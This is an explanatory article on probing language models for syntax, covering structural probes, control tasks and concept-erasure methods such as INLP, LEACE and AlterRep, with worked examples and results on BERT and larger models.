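# Probing language models for syntactic structure: one probe or several linear classifiers

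## Probes, linear classifiers, and the gap between encoding and use

Probing is a method for finding out what information a language model's internal vectors hold. A researcher feeds sentences to the model, records its vectors, and trains a much smaller model, called a probe, to predict some property of the words from them, such as whether a noun is singular or how deep a word sits in the grammatical structure of its sentence. The language model stays fixed throughout. If the probe predicts well on new sentences, the vectors encode the property, but the language model may not use it. To test for use, researchers do causal probing, in which they use the probe to edit the vectors and check whether the model's predictions change in the way grammar predicts. The results for syntax depend heavily on how the researcher constructs the edit, particularly on whether it comes from one probe or from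 several linear classifiers. Most of the evidence concerns BERT, which Google released in 2018, and other models that are small by today's standards.

### Embeddings, prediction and parse trees

*Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, an explainer by John Hewitt, uses the example sentence *The chef who ran to the store was out of food*. A language model splits the sentence into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, a list of numbers called its embedding. The list has 768 entries in the smaller version of BERT and 1,024 in the larger one. At the start, *store* gets the same word vector in every sentence. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which recomputes every vector using information from the others, so after several layers the vector for *store* also reflects the words around it. "Embedding" here means the vector at any one layer, not just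 the first. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) explains that older systems gave each word a single static vector and so had no record of word order or context.

Language models are trained without being given a grammar. BERT learns by predicting hidden words from the text on both sides. Most current language models learn by predicting the next word instead. Given *The chef who ran to the store*, they assign a probability to every possible next word. Syntax helps with both tasks. For example, the choice between *was* and *were* after this phrase depends on *chef*, six words before the verb, and not on *store*, right next to it. *Was* would still be correct if *store* were changed to *stores*.

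A parse tree records this sort of dependence. In the kind used here, every word is a node, and an edge joins each word to the word it depends on. The distance between two words is the number of edges on the path between them. *Chef* and *was* are one edge apart, and *store* and *was* are four apart, because the path between them runs through *to*, *ran* and *chef*. A word's depth is its distance from the root of the tree, so with *was* at the root, *chef* has depth 1 and *store* has depth 4.

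### A linear classifier in two dimensions

For a property with two values, such as singular versus plural, the simplest probe is a linear classifier. It computes a score $w \cdot h + b$ from an embedding $h$ and predicts "singular" if the score is positive and "plural" if it is negative. The vector $w$ defines a direction in the embedding space. The points with a score of zero form a flat boundary perpendicular to $w$, which is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and a hyperplane in higher dimensions.

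Suppose embeddings had two entries instead of 768, and training produced $w = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $b = 0$. If the embedding of *chef* is $h = (2, 1)$, its score is $0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2$, so the classifier predicts singular. The projection of $h$ onto $w$ is the part of $h$ that lies along $w$, here $2w = (1.2, 1.6)$. Subtracting it from $h$ leaves $(0.8, -0.6)$, which scores zero. This remainder lies in the classifier's null space, the set of all vectors $v$ with $w \cdot v = 0$. The null space is a line in this example, but with 768 entries it has 767 dimensions, so moving an embedding into the null space of one classifier preserves most of the embedding.

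This geometry suggests two ways to edit $h$. Subtracting the projection once moves $h$ to $(0.8, -0.6)$, where the score is $0$ and the classifier can't distinguish singular from plural. Subtracting it twice moves $h$ to $(-0.4, -2.2)$, where the score is $-2$, as strongly plural as the original was singular.

Neither edit guarantees that number has been removed or changed for anything other than the original classifier. If singular nouns tend to fall at one end of the null-space line and plural nouns at the other, a new classifier trained on the projected vectors will easily recover number. Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, point out that this often happens because several directions can each partly capture the same property. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), repeatedly trains a new classifier and projects out its direction.

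### The structural probe

A parse tree is more than a two-way property, and Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, found a neat way to look for a whole one. Their structural probe is a single matrix $B$ that maps embeddings into a space of at most the original size. The predicted distance between words $i$ and $j$ is

$$\|B(h_i - h_j)\|^2 = \big(B(h_i - h_j)\big)^{T}\big(B(h_i - h_j)\big),$$

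and training adjusts $B$ until these numbers match the distances in human-made parse trees as closely as possible. For each sentence, the loss adds up the absolute errors over all pairs of words and divides by the square of the sentence length, because that is how many pairs there are. In the chef sentence the target is 1 for *chef* and *was*, and 4 for *store* and *was*.

Hewitt and Manning used squared distance because it worked better in practice. The Pythagorean theorem suggests why it can work at all. If every edge of the tree is a step of length one at right angles to all the other steps, squared distances add up along a path, so a word four edges away is at a squared distance of 4.

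A second version of the probe predicts depth by fitting $\|Bh_i\|^2$ to each word's distance from the root. Depth determines the direction of each edge, because the deeper of two words joined by an edge is the dependent.

To score the distance probe, Hewitt and Manning connect all the words of a sentence by the set of edges with the smallest total predicted distance (a minimum spanning tree). The undirected unlabeled attachment score (UUAS) is the percentage of the true edges that this tree contains, ignoring direction, labels and punctuation. On English newspaper text, layer 15 of the larger BERT reached 82.5, compared with a baseline of 48.9 from joining each word to the next. ELMo, an older recurrent network, got 77.0 from its first contextual layer and only 26.8 from word vectors without context. A network of ELMo's shape with random, untrained weights got 59.8, which is high for a network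 that has learned nothing from context, but still far below BERT. Letting $B$ use more than 64 or 128 dimensions brought no further gain.

So something in BERT's geometry is tree-like, but it is harder to say how much. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (Hall Maudslay et al., 2020) compared the structural probe with a more traditional parser that had an identical lightweight parameterization. The parser scored higher in seven of nine languages, by 11.1 points in English. The UUAS therefore depends on both the embeddings and the probe, so the score of 82.5 doesn't measure BERT alone. Hewitt and Manning would probably not object, since they expected a deep network to parse better than their probe and built the probe to test one strict claim about the geometry of the space.

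### What a high score is worth

Suppose a probe predicts the part of speech of each word with 97% accuracy. It may have detected part of speech in the embedding, or it may have only identified the word and memorized from its training data that *store*, for example, is usually a noun.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested how well probes can memorize words. They assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random and kept that tag for every occurrence, so *store* might always count as a preposition. Because no language model can have learned these assignments from text, a probe can only do well on them by memorizing words. On ELMo embeddings, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network that can draw curved boundaries, scored 97.3% and 92.8%.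 The MLP was thus only 0.1 points better on real tags but 21.6 points better on random ones.

Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity. Later work on interventions uses that word for something else, so "control-task gap" is less ambiguous. The gap was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the MLP. Layers can also rank differently by gap than by plain accuracy. ELMo's first layer has higher plain accuracy than its second, 97.2 to 96.6, but the second has the larger gap, 31.4 to 26.0. One explanation is that word identity is easier to extract from the first layer and the probe relies on it.

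The case for simple probes is good but incomplete. An MLP with default settings identified each word's parent in the parse tree with 92.3% accuracy, compared with 89.0% for the simpler bilinear probe. Hewitt and Liang concluded that bilinear probes cannot extract some information about trees.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the preference for simple probes outright. They treat probing as an estimate of mutual information, meaning how much an embedding $R$ reduces uncertainty about a property $T$:

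$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R) \ \ge\ H(T) - H_q(T \mid R).$$

Here $H(T)$ and $H(T \mid R)$ are the uncertainty before and after seeing the embedding, and $H_q(T \mid R)$ is the probe's average prediction loss (its cross-entropy). That loss can never fall below $H(T \mid R)$, so every probe underestimates the information, and a better probe underestimates it by less. On this view, deliberately choosing a weak probe gives a worse estimate. Pimentel and colleagues add that the ideal solver of a control task is a lookup table. Rewarding a large gap therefore rewards probes that are bad at memorizing, although memorizing words is a legitimate part of knowing a language.

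Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that, by their own argument, a perfect probe would measure English and reveal nothing about BERT. If no two words in context ever share exactly the same embedding, one could in principle reconstruct the sentence from BERT's embeddings, so the embeddings would hold exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does. People actually want to know how easily that information can be extracted, but Pimentel and colleagues leave ease of extraction for others to define.

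Belinkov's critical review *Probing Classifiers* (2022) describes a proposal by Voita and Titov to penalize a probe for its complexity as well as its errors. Belinkov also reports that Zhu and Rudzicz found control tasks nearly equivalent to the alternative Pimentel and colleagues had proposed. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questioned the premise of control tasks on different grounds. Its probe scored 74.48% on random tags but appeared highly selective on a different test, so control-task accuracy may not come from the probe alone. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) still uses adapted control tasks, on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to study a question unrelated to syntax.

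The reconstruction argument matters more than any of the accuracies for judging whether the model uses a property. If the embeddings keep everything about the sentence, finding a property in them is very weak evidence that the later layers use it.

### Reading a property and relying on it

The gap between encoding and use comes from how probing works. Researchers train the probe after the language model has finished training, using labels the model never had, and they measure the probe's accuracy without using the model's own predictions. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* acknowledges that probing tests a proxy, namely whether this kind of probe can extract the property. In the chef sentence, a probe may well read "singular" off the embedding at the gap in the sentence while the model chooses *was* based on another part of that vector, or on the embedding at *chef*.

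In an experiment Belinkov describes, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data in which every example had the same value of some linguistic property, so the property was useless for the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' embeddings.

*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) reports a starker case, though its tasks did not concern syntax. Xun trained linear probes on six sizes of the Pythia language model, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points during training. From the earliest checkpoint on, the probes scored at least 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Xun then added the probe's direction to the embedding and measured the change in the model's preference for the right answer. In 43 of the 48 combinations of size and checkpoint, the effect was indistinguishable from that of a random direction. The edit was harmful in four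 combinations and helped in one. Larger edits did not produce an effect in the cases that had shown none.

This shows that a good direction for reading is not necessarily a good direction for writing. It does not prove that the models ignored the information, since Xun edited only one direction at one place and says that a null result does not make steering impossible. When any causal probe finds no effect, the model may not use the property, or the edit may have missed the part that the model does use, which would be a false negative.

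### Removal, replacement and two ways to build an edit

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) describes the fixed routine of causal probing. Researchers run the sentence up to some layer, edit an embedding there with a probe, feed the edited embedding into the next layer, and compare the final prediction with the original one. With *was* hidden in the chef sentence, they might edit the embedding at the gap, and they would compare the probabilities of *was* and *were*.

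A removal intervention tries to delete the property, so that the embedding no longer favors singular or plural. If the model uses number, it should then predict the verb less accurately. A counterfactual intervention sets the property to another value, here plural, and allows a more specific prediction, that *were* should become more likely and *was* less likely. This result is easier to interpret because almost any damage to an embedding can make predictions worse, but there is no reason to expect random damage to shift them toward the plural.

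Either kind of edit can fail by leaving some of the property behind or by disturbing other things. Canby and colleagues call avoiding the first failure completeness and avoiding the second selectivity, in the newer sense of the word. They measure both with validation probes that were not used to make the edit.

In the single-probe design, the edit is based on one trained probe, which may be linear or nonlinear. If the probe is a neural network, researchers usually compute small changes to the embedding that move the probe's output toward the target value, and apply them until the output changes. In the multiple-classifier design, researchers train a linear classifier, remove its direction from the embeddings, train another on what remains, and repeat. The final edit uses all the directions. INLP projects them out, while AlterRep, introduced in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal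 Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021), pushes the embedding across each classifier's boundary.

Using many classifiers is attractive because a model may encode the same property more than once. A single probe needs only one copy to reach high accuracy, and an edit through that probe can leave the other copies for the model to use. Editing through many classifiers is more powerful, but *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) warns that more powerful edits may do more collateral damage, making it impossible to tell what caused the change in behavior.

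Published comparisons rarely vary only the number of classifiers. Canby and colleagues' methods include INLP, AlterRep and gradient-based edits through one MLP. INLP and the MLP edits differ in the number of classifiers, whether the classifiers are linear, and whether the edit removes or replaces information. Other methods show that these choices can be made separately.

| Method | Source of the edit | Linear? | Kind of edit |
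|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | several classifiers | yes | removal |
| AlterRep | several classifiers | yes | counterfactual |
| Gradient edit through an MLP | one probe | no | counterfactual |
| Mean Projection | one direction | yes | removal |
| Iterative gradient-based projection | several probes | no | removal |

The last method, from *Shielded Representations* (2023), replaces INLP's linear classifiers with neural networks. Mean Projection comes from *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), which found that a single projection protected gender information from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the remaining space less. This is evidence that more classifiers don't always remove more information. But gender was not tested as a syntactic property, and the tests measured changes in the embeddings, not in a language model's predictions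 about grammar.

### How little of the evidence is causal

*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) gives the best available count of research in this area. It reviews 337 articles on syntax in Transformers, the architecture behind BERT and nearly all current language models, and extracts 3,074 datapoints from them. The literature search ended in July 2025. BERT and its variants account for 58% of the datapoints, and 69% of the articles test only English.

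Of 147 studies with probing results, 85% report recovering syntactic information, though Graichen and colleagues note that publication bias may have inflated that figure. They also found that models do clearly worse on some areas of grammar than others when researchers test their behavior, while probing success hardly varies between those areas. Because probing succeeds almost everywhere, whether or not the model handles the construction well, it is a poor guide to whether the model uses the information.

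Only 19% of the work in the review uses interventions, and the rest is purely observational. Even the 19% overstates the evidence from causal probing, since it includes interventions that involve no probe, such as flipping the number of a verb by steering a model's activations on Spanish sentences toward those on English ones. Only a fraction of the 19% consists of experiments that edit syntax through a probe, and these also rely heavily on BERT. Canby and colleagues chose BERT for their comparison because so many causal-probing studies had used it.

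## Erasing syntactic categories with repeated linear classifiers

The best-known attempt to remove syntax from a language model is *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020). It removed parts of speech, phrase boundaries and dependency labels (which name the relation between a word and the word it depends on, such as subject or object) from BERT's embeddings and measured how much worse BERT then predicted words. The drop in performance ranged from near-total to none. Because the removal used INLP, all of these results come from the multiple-classifier design, and later work has mostly debated how much of the drop INLP itself caused.

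### INLP step by step

Take coarse parts of speech, with 12 labels such as noun, verb and determiner.

1. Collect embeddings for many words along with their labels (Elazar and colleagues used 100,000 tokens), and train a linear classifier to predict the label. With $k$ labels, the classifier is a matrix $W$ with $k$ rows, one for each label's score.
2. Project every embedding onto the null space of $W$, so that the classifier gives every word the same scores.
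3. Train a new classifier on the projected embeddings, and project again.
4. Stop when the newest classifier comes within one percentage point of the majority baseline, which is the accuracy of always guessing the most common label.

The final edit is the product of all the projections. *Null It Out* proves that each classifier's directions are at right angles to those of every earlier classifier, so this product is also a projection, onto the vectors that every classifier scores as zero.

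Each round can remove as many directions as there are labels. Erasing coarse parts of speech took 22 rounds, or 264 of the 768 directions in the smaller BERT.

### What BERT lost

Elazar and colleagues first edited the embeddings at BERT's last layer, just before the step that turns them into word predictions. They ran the experiment once with the word to be predicted left in the input (unmasked) and once with it hidden (masked). Before editing, BERT predicts the word correctly 94% of the time in the unmasked version and 57% in the masked version.

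Any large edit to BERT's embeddings may reduce accuracy, so the experiment includes two controls. The first removes the same number of randomly chosen directions. If this reduces accuracy as much as removing the property does, the experiment gives no evidence that BERT uses the property. The second restores the property by attaching a 32-number code for the true label to each edited embedding and retraining the prediction step. If accuracy recovers, the missing label can account for the loss.

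These are the unmasked results, in percent. Word accuracy before any edit was 94.1 for the first three properties and 94.0 for the others.

| Property | Labels | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (baseline) | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal | With label given back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 41 | 738 | 76.0 (11.4) | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Fine part of speech | 45 | 585 | 89.5 (13.2) | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
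| Coarse part of speech | 12 | 264 | 92.3 (31.8) | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Named entity | 19 | 133 | 93.5 (86.1) | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| Phrase start | 2 | 36 | 85.1 (59.3) | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| Phrase end | 2 | 22 | 83.1 (58.5) | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

Coarse part of speech gives the cleanest positive result. Removing it cost 32 points, while removing 264 random directions cost fewer than five.

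The dependency result is much weaker than it looks, because INLP removed 738 of the embedding's 768 directions and removing random directions did nearly as much damage. In the masked version, INLP nominally removed 820 directions, more than the embedding has. Targeted and random removal both gave a score of exactly 4.67%, which is probably the score for always predicting the same word.

The label control can also overstate recovery, because adding labels helps even when nothing has been removed. When Elazar and colleagues attached labels to unedited embeddings and retrained, accuracy rose three to four points above the original. Full recovery in the unmasked version therefore means reaching 97% or 98%, which coarse part of speech does and dependency labels miss by a wide margin. In the masked version, the true label of a hidden word gives BERT information it never fully had. Accuracy with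 coarse labels rose to 66.5%, well above the intact model's 57%, so we can infer little from such a recovery about what else the edit removed.

The words BERT got wrong are more convincing evidence. Removing coarse part-of-speech information in the masked version cut accuracy on determiners such as *the* from 82% to 17% and on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. BERT began to put content words where function words belonged, for example *rotate* for *and*, and *final* for *a*. Across 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, it predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the edit and 3,982 times after. General damage could lower accuracy, but it wouldn't obviously produce this pattern, which is what one would expect if BERT had lost information about which category of word comes next.

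### Easy to decode, not necessarily used

Elazar and colleagues concluded that how well a probe can decode a property doesn't predict how much the property matters to the model. They reported a rank correlation close to zero between probe accuracy and the effect of removing the property (p = 0.87).

That correlation is weak support because it rests on six properties and on raw accuracy. Named entities have the highest probe accuracy mainly because 86% of words carry the same label. After subtracting the majority baseline from each probe score in the same table, the rank correlation between decodability and lost accuracy is 0.77, but with six points that isn't statistically significant either.

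Individual comparisons show more clearly that a probe's gain over its baseline can be a poor guide to the effect of removing what it detects. A probe for phrase starts beats its baseline by 26 points, yet removing phrase starts did not hurt performance. Removing named entities lowered performance by 11 points, even though the probe for them beats its baseline by only seven.

Elazar and colleagues repeated the removal at each layer. With words unmasked, probes could predict coarse part of speech from every layer with over 80% accuracy, but removing it did the most harm at layer 11 of 12. With words masked, removing it did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes predicted it best in the later layers. These results conflict with an influential earlier account that BERT handles parts of speech in its early layers, which was based on where the information was easiest to extract.

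The null result for phrase boundaries concerns only the last layer, where BERT has already done nearly all its processing, so it doesn't show that BERT never uses them. In the masked version, removing phrase boundaries from the middle layers did reduce accuracy, most clearly at layer 6 for phrase ends. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process this information earlier and no longer need it at the end.

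INLP removes only what a linear classifier can read, so BERT's later, nonlinear layers can recover a property erased from an early layer. With words unmasked, erasing coarse part of speech from any one of the first seven layers lowered the scores of new probes on later layers by only 6 to 13 points, because those layers had largely rebuilt the property. *Null It Out* had already found that static word vectors keep nonlinear information after erasure. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier could only guess a word's gender association, but a small neural network still got it right 85% of the time. A null result at an early layer may therefore be a false negative.

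### Do the rounds count encodings?

INLP needed 18 rounds to erase phrase starts from the last layer, but this does not show that BERT stores phrase starts 18 times or spreads them over 36 directions. *Null It Out* encouraged that inference by describing gender as spanning "dozens to hundreds" of orthogonal directions. Two years later, some of the same researchers showed why the inference is wrong.

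Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, introduced a method called R-LACE. It fixes the number of directions to remove in advance and looks for the projection $P$ that leaves even the best linear classifier as badly off as possible:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{P}\ \sum_n \ell\big(y_n,\ \theta^{T} P x_n\big).$$

Here $x_n$ is an embedding, $y_n$ is its label, $\theta$ is the classifier and $\ell$ is the loss. In practice, R-LACE alternates between updating the classifier to lower the loss and updating the projection to raise it. INLP instead removes the direction that the current classifier used, without searching for the projection that would most increase the next classifier's loss.

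On BERT embeddings of short biographies, a linear classifier identified the subject's gender with 99.3% accuracy. Removing a single R-LACE direction lowered this to 52.5%, slightly below the majority baseline. Removing INLP's first direction lowered it only to 99.0%, and INLP took about 100 rounds to have the same effect as R-LACE. By then, the accuracy of a classifier predicting the person's profession had fallen from 79.1% to 71.9%, compared with 78.9% after R-LACE. Ravfogel and colleagues contrast the single-direction result with the earlier hypothesis that capturing gender takes many directions.

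*Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) explains the extra rounds with a two-dimensional example. Let $s$ be a signal that is positive for singular words and negative for plural ones, let $n$ be unrelated noise of the same size, and let the embedding be $(s+n,\ n)$. The best classifier, with direction $(1,-1)$, subtracts the second entry from the first, which cancels the noise and recovers $s$ exactly.

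INLP now projects out $(1,-1)$. What remains lies along $(1,1)$ and is proportional to $s+2n$, which still contains $s$. If $s$ and $n$ follow a normal distribution, a new classifier will therefore be right about 65% of the time. INLP then removes that direction too, so it takes two rounds to erase one signal and leaves nothing of the embedding. Projecting out $(1,0)$ would have removed all trace of $s$ in one round and left $(0, n)$.

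Jin and colleagues prove more generally that, for embeddings of the form $(s+an,\ n)$, a least-squares variant of INLP takes one round when $a=0$ and two otherwise. Changing $a$ mixes the coordinates differently but loses no information, so the number of rounds can't be a count of what the embedding contains. Practical training can exaggerate the effect. In one simulation, the target needed two dimensions and each round removed two at once. The procedure stopped after one round in all 20 runs with unmixed coordinates, but averaged 5.75 rounds when $a=1$, even with runs capped at eight.

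Many of the later rounds of INLP may find little. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* reports that one Mean Projection followed by random projections changed the embedding space in the same overall ways as a full run of INLP. New work still reports how many directions INLP finds, however. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) ran INLP on Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B until the classifiers were at chance, and lists between 18 and 36 directions for traits such as refusing requests or using emoji. These counts depend on the procedure as well as the models.

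BERT may still encode a property more than once, but detecting this takes other experiments.

### Why $k-1$ dimensions are enough

Linear erasure means that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) shows that this holds if and only if every class has the same mean embedding.

One half of the proof follows from Jensen's inequality. The usual training losses are convex, so a linear classifier's average loss on a class is at least its loss on the class's mean embedding. If all the class means are equal, the classifier can do no better than if every word had that same embedding, which is no better than ignoring its input.

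To erase a property with $k$ classes, then, it is enough to make $k$ means coincide. Write $\mu_j$ for the mean of class $j$, $p_j$ for the share of words in that class and $\mu$ for the overall mean. By the definition of an average,

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} p_j(\mu_j - \mu) = 0.$$

Any one of the $k$ differences $\mu_j-\mu$ therefore follows from the rest, so together they span at most $k-1$ dimensions. Projecting out that span makes all the class means equal. A two-way property such as phrase start requires removing only one direction, the line between the two means. In the example above, the singular and plural means differ only along $(1,0)$, which is why projecting out that direction worked immediately. Coarse parts of speech require removing at most 11 dimensions and dependency labels at most 40, whereas INLP removed 264 and 738, respectively.

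The guarantee covers only linear classifiers with convex losses, on data whose class means match those used to compute the edit. On other sentences, a new linear classifier may still score slightly above the baseline, and a non-linear one may do much better.

Mean Projection and LEACE both satisfy the condition, but they differ in what else they change. Mean Projection drops the offending directions and whatever lies along them. On $(s+n,\ n)$ it returns $(0,n)$, so the noise in the first entry disappears with the signal. LEACE returns $(n,n)$. It uses the correlation between the two entries to work out which part of the first one to keep, and its average squared change is half as large. The general formula is

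$$r(x) = x - A^{+} Q A (x-\mu),$$

where $A$ rescales the embeddings so that they vary equally in all directions without correlations, $A^{+}$ undoes the rescaling, and $Q$ projects onto the dimensions that separate the class means in the rescaled space. Belrose and colleagues prove that no other linear erasure with a constant shift changes the embeddings less on average.

They also repeated part of the amnesic experiment on unmasked BERT, with 18 coarse parts of speech. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360, and a classifier still scored above the baseline afterward. LEACE had little effect up to layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11, the layer Elazar and colleagues had identified. In this replication, INLP had its largest effect at layer 6. The LEACE result independently supports the original finding about layer 11, with a much smaller edit.

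### The 2025 re-run

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) were the first to run the full set of controls, in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. They repeated the experiment on BERT for dependency labels and both kinds of part of speech. Their version of Mean Projection uses one direction per class, one more than the theory requires. The table gives unmasked word accuracy after each removal, with the matching random control in parentheses. The intact model scored 94.1.

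| Removal method | Dependency label | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, original | 7.1 (12.3) | 12.3 (56.5) | 61.9 (89.7) |
| INLP, re-run | 8.7 (4.7) | 14.6 (4.9) | 73.0 (90.2) |
| Mean Projection | 79.5 (94.0) | 65.4 (93.9) | 86.9 (94.1) |
| LEACE | 86.8 (93.7) | 71.0 (94.0) | 90.2 (94.0) |

With INLP, two of the three results failed the random control, because removing random directions did more harm than removing the targeted ones for dependency labels and fine parts of speech. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the change to chance factors in INLP's training, which determine how many rounds it takes. Fine parts of speech needed 13 rounds in 2020 but now needed 17, or 765 directions instead of 585. The model was the same, which is another reason not to treat the number of rounds as a property of BERT.

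Mean Projection and LEACE passed the tests for all three properties. Random removal of the same size lowered accuracy by less than half a point, while targeted removal lowered it by 4 to 29 points. Restoring the true labels raised accuracy to almost 97% in every case, whereas with INLP it recovered to only 87% for dependency labels. The masked version showed the same pattern.

The claim that BERT uses parts of speech and dependency labels to predict words therefore has better evidence than it originally did, but the effects are smaller. Removing dependency labels lowers word-prediction accuracy by 7 to 15 points instead of 87. Fine parts of speech now matter more than dependency labels, which reverses the original order. This is consistent with what Elazar and colleagues claimed, since they declined to rank the properties.

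The special role of function words mostly remains too. Both newer methods cut accuracy on determiners by 68 points and on conjunctions by at least 60, with little or no loss on nouns and verbs. The exception is particles, such as the *to* in *to run*, where accuracy fell most in the original masked experiment but did not fall with either newer method. The breakdown seems to use few examples per category, and all the reported results come from single runs.

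The re-run also supports the claim that how well a probe can decode a property is a poor guide to how much the model uses it. Probes decoded fine and coarse parts of speech about equally well, at 90% and 92%, but removing the fine categories hurt the model's performance at least four times as much as removing the coarse ones.

It did not retest phrase boundaries, which had provided the most striking example. The original data were unavailable, and Dobrzeniecka and colleagues argued that the newer methods were unlikely to find an effect where INLP had found none. That is a reasonable expectation for the last layer. If INLP left linear classifiers at the baseline, it must have brought the class means close together, so the one direction that Mean Projection would remove lies mostly within the 36 directions that INLP had already removed without harm. Whether the newer methods would find an effect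 in earlier layers remains an open question.

### Beyond BERT

LEACE makes such small edits that Belrose and colleagues could apply it at every layer of a model in one pass, which they call concept scrubbing. This prevents later layers from rebuilding the property in a linear form. They erased parts of speech from Llama models with up to 30 billion parameters and Pythia models with up to 12 billion, and all seven models became much worse at predicting the next word. The 30-billion-parameter Llama's loss rose from 0.62 to 1.96 bits per byte of text, but stayed at 0.62 when they erased random directions instead.

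This extends the basic finding well beyond BERT, but the size of the effect again depends on the method. Spectral attribute removal, which meets the same condition on class means but lacks LEACE's correction for correlations, raised the loss of the 7-billion-parameter Llama from 0.69 to 3.24, while LEACE raised it to 1.73. Belrose and colleagues concluded that they would have overestimated the role of parts of speech if they had used only spectral attribute removal.

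LEACE may also overestimate how much a model relies on part-of-speech information. After scrubbing, the two largest Pythia models had losses of 3.57 and 3.20, worse than the 2.66 achievable from word frequencies alone. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information should still be able to use those frequencies, so scrubbing probably disrupted something else too. Counterfactual interventions such as AlterRep are less prone to this problem.

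## Changing relative-clause membership with eight linear classifiers

AlterRep uses INLP's linear classifiers to change a property instead of erasing it. Shauli Ravfogel, Grusha Prasad, Tal Linzen and Yoav Goldberg introduced the method in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* to test whether BERT uses the boundaries of relative clauses when it chooses between *is* and *are*. Their main results come from edits with eight classifiers, but they also varied that number.

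### What grammar predicts

In *The skater the officers love ___ happy*, the relative clause *the officers love* modifies the noun *skater*. The hidden verb belongs to the main clause, so it should be *is*, to agree with *skater*. A verb inside the relative clause, such as *love*, agrees with *officers*. If BERT's predictions follow English grammar, an edit that makes BERT treat the hidden verb as part of the relative clause should make *are* more likely. The opposite edit, which marks the verb more firmly as outside the clause, should make *is* more likely.

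The edit targets clause membership, but the experiment measures verb number. Clause membership affects the verb's number only when the two nouns differ in number. In *The skater the officer loves ___ happy*, both nouns are singular, so the verb should be *is* whether BERT places it inside or outside the relative clause, and the edit should have no effect. An edit that merely favored plural verbs would affect this sentence as well as one whose nouns differ in number.

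Linguists call a noun like *officers* in the first sentence an attractor, because the verb can wrongly agree with it in number. Most of the test sentences come from *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (Marvin and Linzen, 2018), which uses minimal pairs such as *The farmer that the parents love swims* and the same sentence with *swim*. Marvin and Linzen singled out clauses of this kind as most clearly requiring a hierarchical representation, since a model has to distinguish the main clause's subject from the embedded clause's.

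### Crossing every boundary at once

Suppose INLP has found $m$ directions $w_1, \dots, w_m$, each of length one and at right angles to the others, and that a positive score $w_i \cdot h$ means "inside a relative clause". Any embedding $h$ then splits into a part that all the classifiers ignore and a part along each direction:

$$h = h_N + \sum_{i=1}^{m} (w_i \cdot h)\, w_i .$$

Here $h_N$ is the projection of $h$ onto the null space that all the classifiers share. AlterRep leaves $h_N$ alone and changes the other parts. The "outside" version $h^-$ and the "inside" version $h^+$ are

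$$h^- = h_N + \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{m} (-1)^{s_i} (w_i \cdot h)\, w_i, \qquad h^+ = h_N + \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{m} (-1)^{1-s_i} (w_i \cdot h)\, w_i,$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if $w_i \cdot h \ge 0$ and 0 otherwise, and the positive number $\alpha$ sets the size of the edit. The powers of $-1$ just give every score the same sign, so a shorter way to write both formulas is

$$h^{\pm} = h_N \pm \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{m} |w_i \cdot h|\, w_i .$$

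Take two directions, $\alpha = 4$, and an embedding with scores of 0.5 and −0.2. The first classifier places the word inside a relative clause, and the second places it outside.

| Embedding | Score along $w_1$ | Score along $w_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| After INLP removal | 0 | 0 |
| After AlterRep, "outside" | −2.0 | −0.8 |
| After AlterRep, "inside" | 2.0 | 0.8 |

After either AlterRep edit, the classifiers agree and the rest of the embedding is unchanged. With $\alpha = 1$, the edit would reflect the embedding across each boundary where it was on the wrong side and leave it in place where it was already on the right side. With $\alpha = 4$, the edit overshoots, and even a score that already had the right sign becomes four times as large.

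Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues prove that every classifier assigns the edited embedding to the target class. When classifier $j$ scores $h^-$, the null-space part and the other directions contribute nothing because they are at right angles to $w_j$, so the score is $-\alpha\,|w_j \cdot h|$, which is negative. If the directions were not at right angles to each other, moving the embedding along one would change its score on another, and could push it back across a boundary it had already crossed.

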